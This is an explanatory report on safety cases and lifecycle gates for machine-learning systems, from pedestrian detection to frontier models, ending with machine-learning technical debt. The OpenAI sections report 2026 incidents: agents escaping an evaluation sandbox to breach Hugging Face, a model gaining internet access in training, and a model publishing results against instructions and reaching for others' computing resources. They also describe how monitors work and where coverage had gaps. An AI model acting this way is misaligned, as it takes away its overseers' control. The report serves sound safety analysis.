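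At the data management stage, AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. To make the 80-metre requirement testable, the SMIRK team required images of pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. It varied the starting distance, speed and direction of the simulated pedestrians to produce 616 scenarios, and ran each with eight different pedestrian figures, giving 4,928 in total. A table links the model's requirements to the data requirements that support them, so the team can trace the hazard through to the images.

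Developers then have to split the data into three sets: development data for training, internal test data for comparing models, and verification data for an independent final test. The SMIRK team never put the same pedestrian figure in two sets. It trained the model on two men and a woman, and kept another woman, a child and a construction worker for verification. This is a demanding test of whether the model can handle people it has not seen. The simulator offered only one child, a boy, so keeping him for verification left no children in the training images, although the collection as a whole includes every type of pedestrian the team required.

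In the model learning stage, developers have to record the reasons for their main decisions. If no candidate model meets the requirements, they return to the data or the requirements. Borg and colleagues found that the formula for ranking candidates contained important safety decisions, because it set how many missed pedestrians to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. They concluded that the whole team should agree on the formula, even though it looks like a technical detail.

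**Verification.** Each requirement needs at least one verification activity, done by people sufficiently independent of the developers. For SMIRK's distance requirement, they run the chosen model on the three unseen figures and compare its accuracy within 80 metres with the required 93 per cent.

Hawkins and colleagues want verification data that test a model "to breaking point", such as rare combinations of bad conditions. Developers must not see these data, because they could then fix the examples without fixing the general weakness. A team may also use mathematical proof, but the result can be hard to relate to driving. For example, a proof that tiny changes in pixel values won't alter the model's answer for one image is little evidence of how the model will perform in rain.

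**Deployment.** Finally, the team designs the whole system to cope with the model's remaining errors and tests it in realistic scenarios. In SMIRK, a second model rejects images unlike the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose detector is right in 80 per cent of frames, and which uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But consecutive frames look very similar, so their errors are unlikely to be independent and the real gain is probably smaller.

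The team must also keep checking its assumptions once the system is in operation. If a detector is safe only in daylight, the car should monitor the light level and hand control back to the driver at dusk. Every later update has to go through the deployment stage again to keep the safety evidence from going out of date.

SMIRK's safety case covers a car on an empty road in good weather and contains 34 artefacts. A full safety case for city driving would be far larger. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle.

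### Aviation and road vehicles

Regulators and standards bodies have developed similar schemes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes a W-shaped process for learned components, which is roughly two V-models side by side. In the first V, the team writes requirements for the component, prepares the data, trains the model and verifies the result. In the second, it converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, because the conversion can change the model's behaviour, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. The team also has to check the data and the learning process independently before it verifies the finished component against its requirements.

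EASA set out the process in guidance, including a March 2024 concept paper covering systems that assist or work with people. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

For road vehicles, the older standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as when the camera works but the software fails to recognise a pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, engineers test the system in scenarios they know to be hazardous and then search for unknown ones. They add any they find to the known scenarios and change the design if the remaining risk is too high. Few other processes include a search for hazards missing from their own lists.

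ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. Borg and colleagues referred to it in 2022 as a future standard, and ISO published it in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must later renew, convert into one, or withdraw. Carmakers that follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage datasets through a separate life cycle, analyse the causes of AI errors, and combine the results in a safety argument. They also monitor the component after release. The steps from hazard to evidence are much the same as in AMLAS.

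### Safety cases for frontier AI

A pedestrian detector performs one task, whereas a frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and explain chemistry, often for anyone with an account. Buhl and colleagues nevertheless proposed that the developer of a frontier model write a safety case before major decisions such as deployment. An internal or external reviewer would examine the case, and the board or a regulator would then decide. Those decision-makers would have to treat the system as unsafe unless the argument convinced them otherwise.

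In this proposal, a safety case has four parts:

- **Scope:** the system, its safeguards, who can use it, and the conditions under which the argument holds.
- **Objectives:** what counts as safe enough.
- **Arguments:** the claims that together show that the system meets the objectives.
- **Evidence:** the tests, expert opinions and other results behind the claims.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model to show how the parts fit together. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. Experts set "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and evaluations and outside testers check for signs that the model has crossed one. The case also leaves a margin for improvements from better prompting and further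 training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

The sketch relies heavily on argument because no test could directly measure a risk of one in ten million per year. To support that figure from observation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event. Nearly all the confidence therefore depends on whether the experts put the red lines in the right place. A safety case at least makes this dependence visible, whereas a company may list capability thresholds in a policy without ever explaining why they are low enough. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be adequate for a real system.

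Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on frontier safety cases uses the term but leaves out most of the method. Their main complaint is that proposed frontier safety cases tend to start with a finished model and rest on tests that found nothing wrong. In established industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds at it is only one of the checks.

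They also object to diagrams that put evidence under a claim with no argument connecting the two, and to definitions of harm that count only catastrophes. It is unclear why a flaw in a model's goals should count as a hazard only once the expected damage reaches billions of dollars.

The criticism is fair about emphasis, but the two positions are closer than it implies. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example, but they note that some industries begin the safety case before development and that a safety case could also inform the decision to start a training run. OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 also concerns safety cases for training.

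Feakins and colleagues propose a version in which the developer first identifies the hazards. The developer removes those it can, reduces the risk from the others, and names a person to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case then presents the results. In their example, the top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument considers two hazardous events under this claim: the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it only appears to share its developers' goals. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

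In the weapons branch of the safety case, the developer cannot remove all dangerous knowledge from the enormous training data, so it trains the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Human feedback can also make a model flatter its users, and someone has to explicitly accept that side effect. A staged safety case is a clear improvement on a single round of tests before release, because it records the work done at each stage and shows which stages have none.

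But the example is only an outline. Its evidence comes from published research on various systems, so it does not show that any particular model is safe. It also does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop reducing risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They acknowledge that an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinitely severe. In that case no cost would be grossly disproportionate, and the developer could never stop.

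### Do authors only look for confirming evidence?

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case that should have identified the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that this assumption had undermined the safety case. The company that prepared the case had left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser had failed to stop the company from doing so.

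Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Buhl and colleagues cite her among the critics who think that safety cases can create false assurance, since good ones are hard to write and review. Feakins and colleagues report a related objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

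Even the careful SMIRK project has a data requirement that is harmless but whose main purpose was to make the safety case look complete. The dataset must contain both positive and negative examples. Borg and colleagues explain that they included this requirement mainly to match earlier work and to pre-empt questions from safety assessors.

Feakins and colleagues reply that "paper safety", a document that merely approves what a company has already decided, comes from doing safety cases badly. They argue that if the case is based on hazard analysis from the start, its writers have to collect evidence about what could go wrong. This is a reasonable answer to Greenblatt because it makes collecting evidence part of the method. It is a less convincing answer to Leveson, since people who write a safety case early can also be too confident.

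Separating developers from testers is probably a better defence. AMLAS assigns final testing to people who are looking for failures, and keeps the test data from the developers. This makes it difficult to tune a model to the test, but it doesn't fix a requirement that is too weak. Buhl and colleagues add an outside reviewer, but the Nimrod safety case was flawed despite having an independent adviser.

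Another proposal for frontier AI would have a separate group write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, to be reviewed alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that using the two together would be unhelpful.

Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this, partly because serious accidents are too rare for easy comparison.

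### Can a general-purpose system have a safety case?

Engineers who build very reliable equipment start with an exact description of what each part should do. A sensor, for example, must report a temperature every few milliseconds, within a stated error, over a stated range of conditions, and engineers can test it against that description. Nobody could write a comparable description for an AI system that is supposed to found and run a company. Much of its value would lie in doing things its developers had not thought of, so they would have no complete set of requirements to verify it against.

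The difficulty exists on a smaller scale in ordinary machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues call it a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they manage to write down, and they consider it very hard to produce a complete set of concrete safety requirements for a system in an open environment. Training data are a poor substitute for a safety specification because accidents are rare and the data contain few examples of them.

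A safety case arguably only has to specify what the system must not do. SMIRK's case does not describe good driving, and Buhl and colleagues' sketch does not describe good answers. But "do not break the law" is also far from a testable requirement. A system running a company would meet situations in which lawyers disagree, and its developers would still need some reason to believe it would behave well in all of them.

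Narrowing the task also helps. Developers may be able to show that a model refuses a certain type of request 99.99 per cent of the time under test conditions, but the result could still be misleading if real use is different. AMLAS handles this by limiting the safety case to a stated environment and monitoring whether the system leaves it. For SMIRK, a short list is enough to describe that environment. Buhl and colleagues expect frontier systems to have many users who can use them for open-ended tasks, so a list of permitted conditions would exclude little.

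Arguments from inability avoid much of the problem, because a developer whose model cannot help build a weapon does not need to predict what the model would do in every conversation. Once the model gains that capability, the developer must argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse the capability. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

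The objection is therefore strongest against claims that a highly capable, autonomous system will behave well everywhere. It is weaker against a safety argument about one specific hazard and one set of safeguards, where a developer can still write and test requirements. Long documents describing how a model should behave do not remove the difficulty, because they help only in situations that their writers foresaw or that the model handles as they intended.

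## Safety checks between stages in frontier model development

Nobody can write a complete safety specification for a frontier model, so developers check for particular dangers at particular points in its life cycle. If a model has gained a capability that could cause severe harm, they require stronger safeguards before work continues. Until 2026, most of these checks centred on public release. Several incidents that year happened before release, while OpenAI was training, testing or using its models internally, and the company has since added checks to those stages.

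### The stages and who decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI does all the training during research, when it keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the model can reach. During internal deployment, employees use the model for their own work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, employees can give the model access to much more of the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies more on live monitoring and on alignment, training a model to act as its developers intend. External deployment adds the risk that outsiders will misuse the model.

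The rules for moving between these phases come mostly from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For example, a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon would be High, and OpenAI could not release it without adequate safeguards. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, such as by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development too, whether or not it plans to release them.

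OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, and a committee of the board oversees that decision.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. When OpenAI accepts a remaining risk under this framework, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would stop applying. Reviewers could use that record to spot outdated evidence. OpenAI also acknowledges that passing an evaluation does not prove that a model is below a threshold, because better tools or prompts may later reveal abilities that the evaluation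 missed.

The table includes checks that OpenAI added or proposed in August and September 2026.

| Transition | Check due | Who decides | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining to post-training | Capability evaluations at some point during development | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Stronger safeguards; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
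| Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Structured safety documentation (a proposal) | OpenAI was still drafting the rules in September 2026 | The run waits |
| During training or evaluation with tools | Live monitoring | Safety, security and research teams | The teams pause the activity |
| Limited to wider internal use | Alignment evaluation (for the model Astra) | OpenAI's announcement names nobody | Access stays limited |
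| Internal use to public release | Capability evaluations and a review of safeguards | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No release until the safeguards are adequate |
| After release | Monitoring and incident investigation | Response teams | Containment, repair and sometimes a report to the authorities |

The end of pretraining has the vaguest gate, and the table lists none for its start. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing the risk management work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. A developer who finds a danger before the run can still change the data or the plan, but after an expensive run the developer has a strong reason to keep the result. Developers can delay pretraining. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic says it held back the pretraining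 of new frontier models for six weeks, though it also says safety incidents did not influence the decision.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar gates at the end of 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. Anthropic paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts, and applied them to misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Nine of the twelve policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment only. All twelve developers planned to update their policies, so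 some of these commitments may have changed.

Most of the testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Google DeepMind combines automated tests with red-teaming by specialists, and assesses dangerous capabilities separately from harmful content. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to go ahead.

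### Why the checks moved earlier

Release is a natural place for a gate against misuse, because outsiders can't misuse a model before they have access to it. A gate at release may be too late to prevent a model's own unauthorised actions, because a model that can run code and use other tools may affect real systems the first time its developers run it, including during a test.

Before 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during the development of Critical models and before large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity capability. Many models and uses fell outside both rules, such as a small internal trial or an evaluation of a model below Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

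The 2026 incidents happened in these less protected stages. In July, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a model in training gained limited internet access. A third model had already taken unauthorised actions during limited internal use.

OpenAI later tested the July incident against the safeguards it had been using in its public products, and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that they would probably have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had suitable protection but had not applied it to the evaluation.

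The UK's AI Security Institute took a similar view of the industry in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026). It wrote that capabilities had advanced faster than several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. The institute plans to help develop common practices but does not intend to impose requirements.

### OpenAI's long-running model

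OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is the fullest public account of a frontier model failing after its first checks. The model could work on one problem for very long periods without supervision and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

OpenAI first gave a limited number of employees access and monitored the model. OpenAI soon saw behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted without permission. In one case it published a result on a public website despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI's existing controls were also poorly suited to long tasks, because they checked each action separately, and a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve.

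OpenAI then paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new evaluations, with tasks closer in length to real use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions, because its models got worse at this during long sessions.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI checked the repairs by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access under continued monitoring and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

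This is a sensible way to use a failure, because the new evaluations stay in the process after the repair and later models have to pass them too. The evidence for restoring access is much weaker. The replay tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that OpenAI had used to design them, whereas AMLAS reserves test data that the developers have never seen. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, and it acknowledges that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier behaviour. "Low severity" is also debatable, since in one of the missed cases the model tried, without good reason, to access other employees' computing resources.

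The account leaves out who approved the restart and which results would have prevented it. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the alarm was false, which is convenient but leaves the decision to someone who is waiting for the work to be finished.

### The August pause and the gap in monitoring

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

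OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI reported great cost and delay, which fits the argument for managing risks before training.

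The episode also tested the rule on Critical models. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but let others continue if they met its new security requirements. This may be consistent with the rule, because OpenAI had written stricter requirements by then and did not designate Astra as Critical until 1 September. But the rule gives OpenAI a lot of freedom, since the company both writes the standard for ending the halt and judges whether it has met that standard.

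OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. It had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. The July attack came from an evaluation, which fell into neither category. A checklist could easily hide this gap in task coverage, because a team could truthfully tick "monitor frontier models" while some runs had no monitor.

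For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI has since required monitoring during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token it generates. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

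OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is a good default, but the activity could continue for an hour if both steps took their full time. According to IT之家, by November OpenAI could halt a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the shared infrastructure, so research teams do not each have to build their own.

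The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used for the inference it monitors (inference means running a model to get its output). This overhead varies considerably between kinds of work and, unlike the delay from a two-week pause, recurs with every run.

Some evidence suggests that the new system works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about this incident when it built the system, so the replay is weak evidence. The September incident was a better test because nobody had planned it. The system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing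 the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Detection had worked, but the isolation had failed again about three weeks after the large training run restarted.

### Gates for wider use and for training runs

For Astra, OpenAI also introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. Lehane (2026) announced the evaluation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* but did not specify a passing score.

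The Path to Astra account describes the kind of test such a gate could use. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July incident and gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. However, models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's safety documentation that this limits what its alignment results show about behaviour elsewhere.

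On 28 September OpenAI went further. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives details of the guidelines, which include these tasks:

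- Clean the training data, so that training does not encourage reward hacking.
- Track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds that block further work.
- Store records of the agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter.
- Attack the sandboxes with intermediate versions of the model in training, after a safety analysis, to find weaknesses.
- Monitor the run with a system that alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

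The proposal partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that frontier safety cases usually start with a finished model. It also ties the safety check to a recognisable event. But the guidelines are a list of tasks, not yet an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new capabilities bring new complications.

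A safety case that was sound at the start of a run may also rest on outdated evidence a few weeks later, so developers would need to decide what gain in capability requires a new safety case. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining, internal use or release.

### The argument over iterative deployment

OpenAI argues, based on its experience with its long-running model, that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. It says developers should therefore use iterative deployment, which means releasing a model to a few people, watching it closely, correcting what goes wrong and then widening access.

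If a model takes a serious unauthorised action in one session out of 1,000, and sessions are independent, a test of 100 sessions has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Over 10,000 sessions of internal use, the developer should expect about ten cases. Users also bring tasks that testers did not think of. In a November 2026 paper that Kumari describes, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

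The July account is weaker support for iterative deployment than it first appears. OpenAI's old evaluations suited shorter tasks than the model was doing. Longer evaluations might have found some of the same failures, and the unauthorised publication did happen during an internal evaluation. The account shows convincingly that OpenAI's tests were inadequate for this model, but it doesn't show that better tests would have missed the same failures.

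The main objection is that the first failure may already do harm. If the model in the example can cause a disaster with one action, each of the ten expected cases could be a disaster, and learning from the first would not undo it. This problem is hard to avoid under OpenAI's own framework, because one of its criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI accepts that significant safeguards may be necessary before a threat has ever occurred. It also writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise.

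OpenAI quickly withdrew the publication but could not undo its spread, because other people had already seen the result, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it. The technique was useful and its spread harmed nobody, but the withdrawal would have come too late if the information had been dangerous. In the Hugging Face incident, the first failure affected another company before the model involved had gone through any new release.

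OpenAI proposes iterative deployment alongside testing, so the disagreement is over which failures a developer may leave for deployment to reveal. A developer can reasonably use a limited release to find out whether a model forgets instructions or annoys its users, but not whether it will attack a hospital. Before even a small trial, the developer needs separate grounds for believing that the worst outcomes cannot happen, such as evidence that the model lacks the capability or has no access to the systems it could damage.

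Iterative deployment also depends on the developer noticing failures and being willing to stop. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi expects competition to push companies to give AI agents more autonomy and to remove people from decisions once those people contribute little. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can resist this pressure for a few weeks, but they are not evidence that it would do so for a year.

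Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have since proposed common standards under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. InfoCom reports that the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so it could support a gate at the stage that most lacks one. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

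## Technical debt and fragile machine-learning systems

Gates check a system at particular moments, but people keep changing it in between. How safely they can change it depends partly on the shortcuts they took earlier. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared such shortcuts to borrowing money. A team that skips some design or testing work delivers sooner, but every later change to the hurried code takes longer, and this extra time is the interest on the debt. Suppose a team saves five days by copying code into several places instead of writing it once. If each later change takes an extra half-day, the saving is gone after ten changes.

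In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied the metaphor of technical debt to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and some of their own. The additional debt lies in how parts of the system depend on each other and on data, so a reviewer who reads one file at a time can easily miss it. The paper draws on experience and contains almost no measurements. It predates today's large language models, but most of the mechanisms it describes still occur.

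### How shortcuts make learned systems fragile

Engineers usually limit the effects of a change by dividing a program into parts with few connections between them. A trained model has no such divisions, because it weighs all its inputs together. If the values of one input shift, or a developer adds or removes an input, retraining may change the weights of all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, or "changing anything changes everything", and say it also applies to training settings and the choice of data.

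If developers take the shortcut of feeding every available signal into one model, a later change that improves the results for one group of users can worsen them for another, and the developers may only be looking at the first group. Combining several models doesn't always help. Combinations often work well because the models make different mistakes, so making one model more accurate can worsen the combined result if its remaining mistakes coincide with those of the others. Comparing each group's predictions before and after every change is a better protection.

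Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's predictions without its owners knowing. Predictions often end up in a log or a shared file, and an engineer with a deadline will use whatever data is convenient. If the owners then change the model, even to improve it, they may break one of these systems. Their own tests can still all pass because they don't cover systems the owners don't know about. Requiring permission to read the predictions prevents most of these failures.

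Unstable data dependencies arise when a team saves time by using a signal that somebody else produces and can change. Even a change that makes the signal more accurate can make the system more dangerous. Suppose a temperature sensor reads 2 degrees too high, and a model learns from its readings to raise an alarm at 92 degrees, when the machine is really at 90. If somebody recalibrates the sensor without telling the model's owners, a machine at 91 degrees will give a reading of 91 and will not trigger the alarm. The team could use a frozen copy of the signal until it has checked the new version, but frozen copies go out of date and cost money to maintain.

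Some of these dependencies aren't useful. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones in its model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails for the products that still relied on them. To find such inputs, they recommend regularly leaving out one input at a time and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

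A live model can also influence the data it later learns from. A shop's recommendation model learns from clicks, but customers can only click on products that the model has shown them. Using ordinary training methods is a shortcut that treats the clicks as a fair sample of what customers want, so the clicks may keep reinforcing the model's early predictions. Showing some products at random reduces the problem. Feedback loops between systems are harder to find. For example, one system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews, and each responds to clicks that the other has influenced. Tests before release are unlikely to reveal either kind of loop, because both start only when people use the system.

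Configuration debt builds up in the settings that determine which data a system uses, how it trains and how it checks the results. Developers often treat these settings as an afterthought and may not test them, although a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code. In examples from Sculley and colleagues, one input was logged incorrectly from 14 to 17 September, another doesn't exist before 7 October, and a third is unavailable in production, so the live system needs substitutes. These exceptions are easy to handle, but a developer who overlooks one may train a model on faulty data, and the model will still run normally.

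Developers often add an experimental branch to a working program to try out an idea, then leave it there after the experiment ends. In the one large loss that Sculley and colleagues report, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because old branches like these behaved unexpectedly. The harm came from obsolete code and not from anything a model had learned.

### A correction cascade in numbers

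A correction cascade begins when a team trains a second model to correct the output of one that is almost right for its purpose. This is much quicker than building a replacement. In this invented example, model A estimates the distance from a delivery robot to the nearest obstacle, and its estimates are always 3 metres too low. Another team trains model B, which takes A's estimate and learns to add 3. Months later, A's owners find and repair the fault. The obstacle in the table is 20 metres away.

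| Situation | A's estimate | B's correction | Final estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 17 m | None | 17 m | 3 m too low |
| A with B | 17 m | +3 m | 20 m | None |
| A repaired, B unchanged | 20 m | +3 m | 23 m | 3 m too high |

After the repair, A does better on its own tests. B's last test results are out of date, even though nobody has changed B, because it passed those tests with the old version of A. The robot used to underestimate the distance and brake too early, which was annoying, but it now overestimates the distance by 3 metres and may hit somebody.

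If the owners notice the problem, they may well undo the repair, because the robot worked better when A was faulty. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock". Repairs become even harder when another team builds a third model on top of B, because repairing A then means retraining two other models in the right order. Sculley and colleagues suggest giving A enough information to learn the correction itself, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

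Under the dependency rules of Ritz and colleagues, repairing A would reopen B's tests, unless B is an undeclared consumer of A's estimates, meaning that nobody has recorded that B uses them.

### Counting the debt that developers admit

Hidden debt is hard to count, so researchers often count the debt that developers admit in code comments, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt.

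Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, compared 318 machine-learning projects with 318 other projects, all public and written mainly in Python. They found the projects by keyword search, excluded copies, very small projects and those with a month or less of history, and checked by hand that only the first group used machine learning. A text classifier searched for admissions of technical debt in about 424,000 comments from the machine-learning projects and 1.5 million from the others. It could recognise admissions without the word "TODO", such as a remark that 300 rounds of training seem good enough.

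The median share of comments admitting debt was twice as high in the machine-learning projects as in the others, and the debt appeared earlier. Code for preparing data and building models was more prone to it than code for validation and deployment. But the machine-learning projects were also younger, had fewer contributors and changed more code at a time, and 53 of them were in a mixed category of mostly educational projects. Some of the difference in debt may therefore come from the projects' age or purpose.

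*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) repeated the comparison with 159 projects of each type and added 159 projects built around large language models (LLMs).

| Measure | LLM projects | Other machine-learning projects | Projects without machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time until a project's first admitted debt | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
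| Admitted debt later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Files with debt whose first admitted debt was later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The machine-learning projects now had only 1.27 times as much admitted debt as the projects without machine learning. The researchers think that better tools and more mature practices have narrowed the gap. However, the two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the researchers divided the total number of admissions by the total number of comments, which gives large projects more influence, while Bhatia and colleagues compared the medians of projects.

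Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 of the classifier's hits in the LLM projects by hand and found that 44 per cent were false alarms. At that rate, the true share in those projects would be about 2.2 per cent. They report no such check for the other two groups of projects. If 44 per cent of the hits were false in the machine-learning projects but only 29 per cent in the projects without machine learning, the difference between those groups would disappear.

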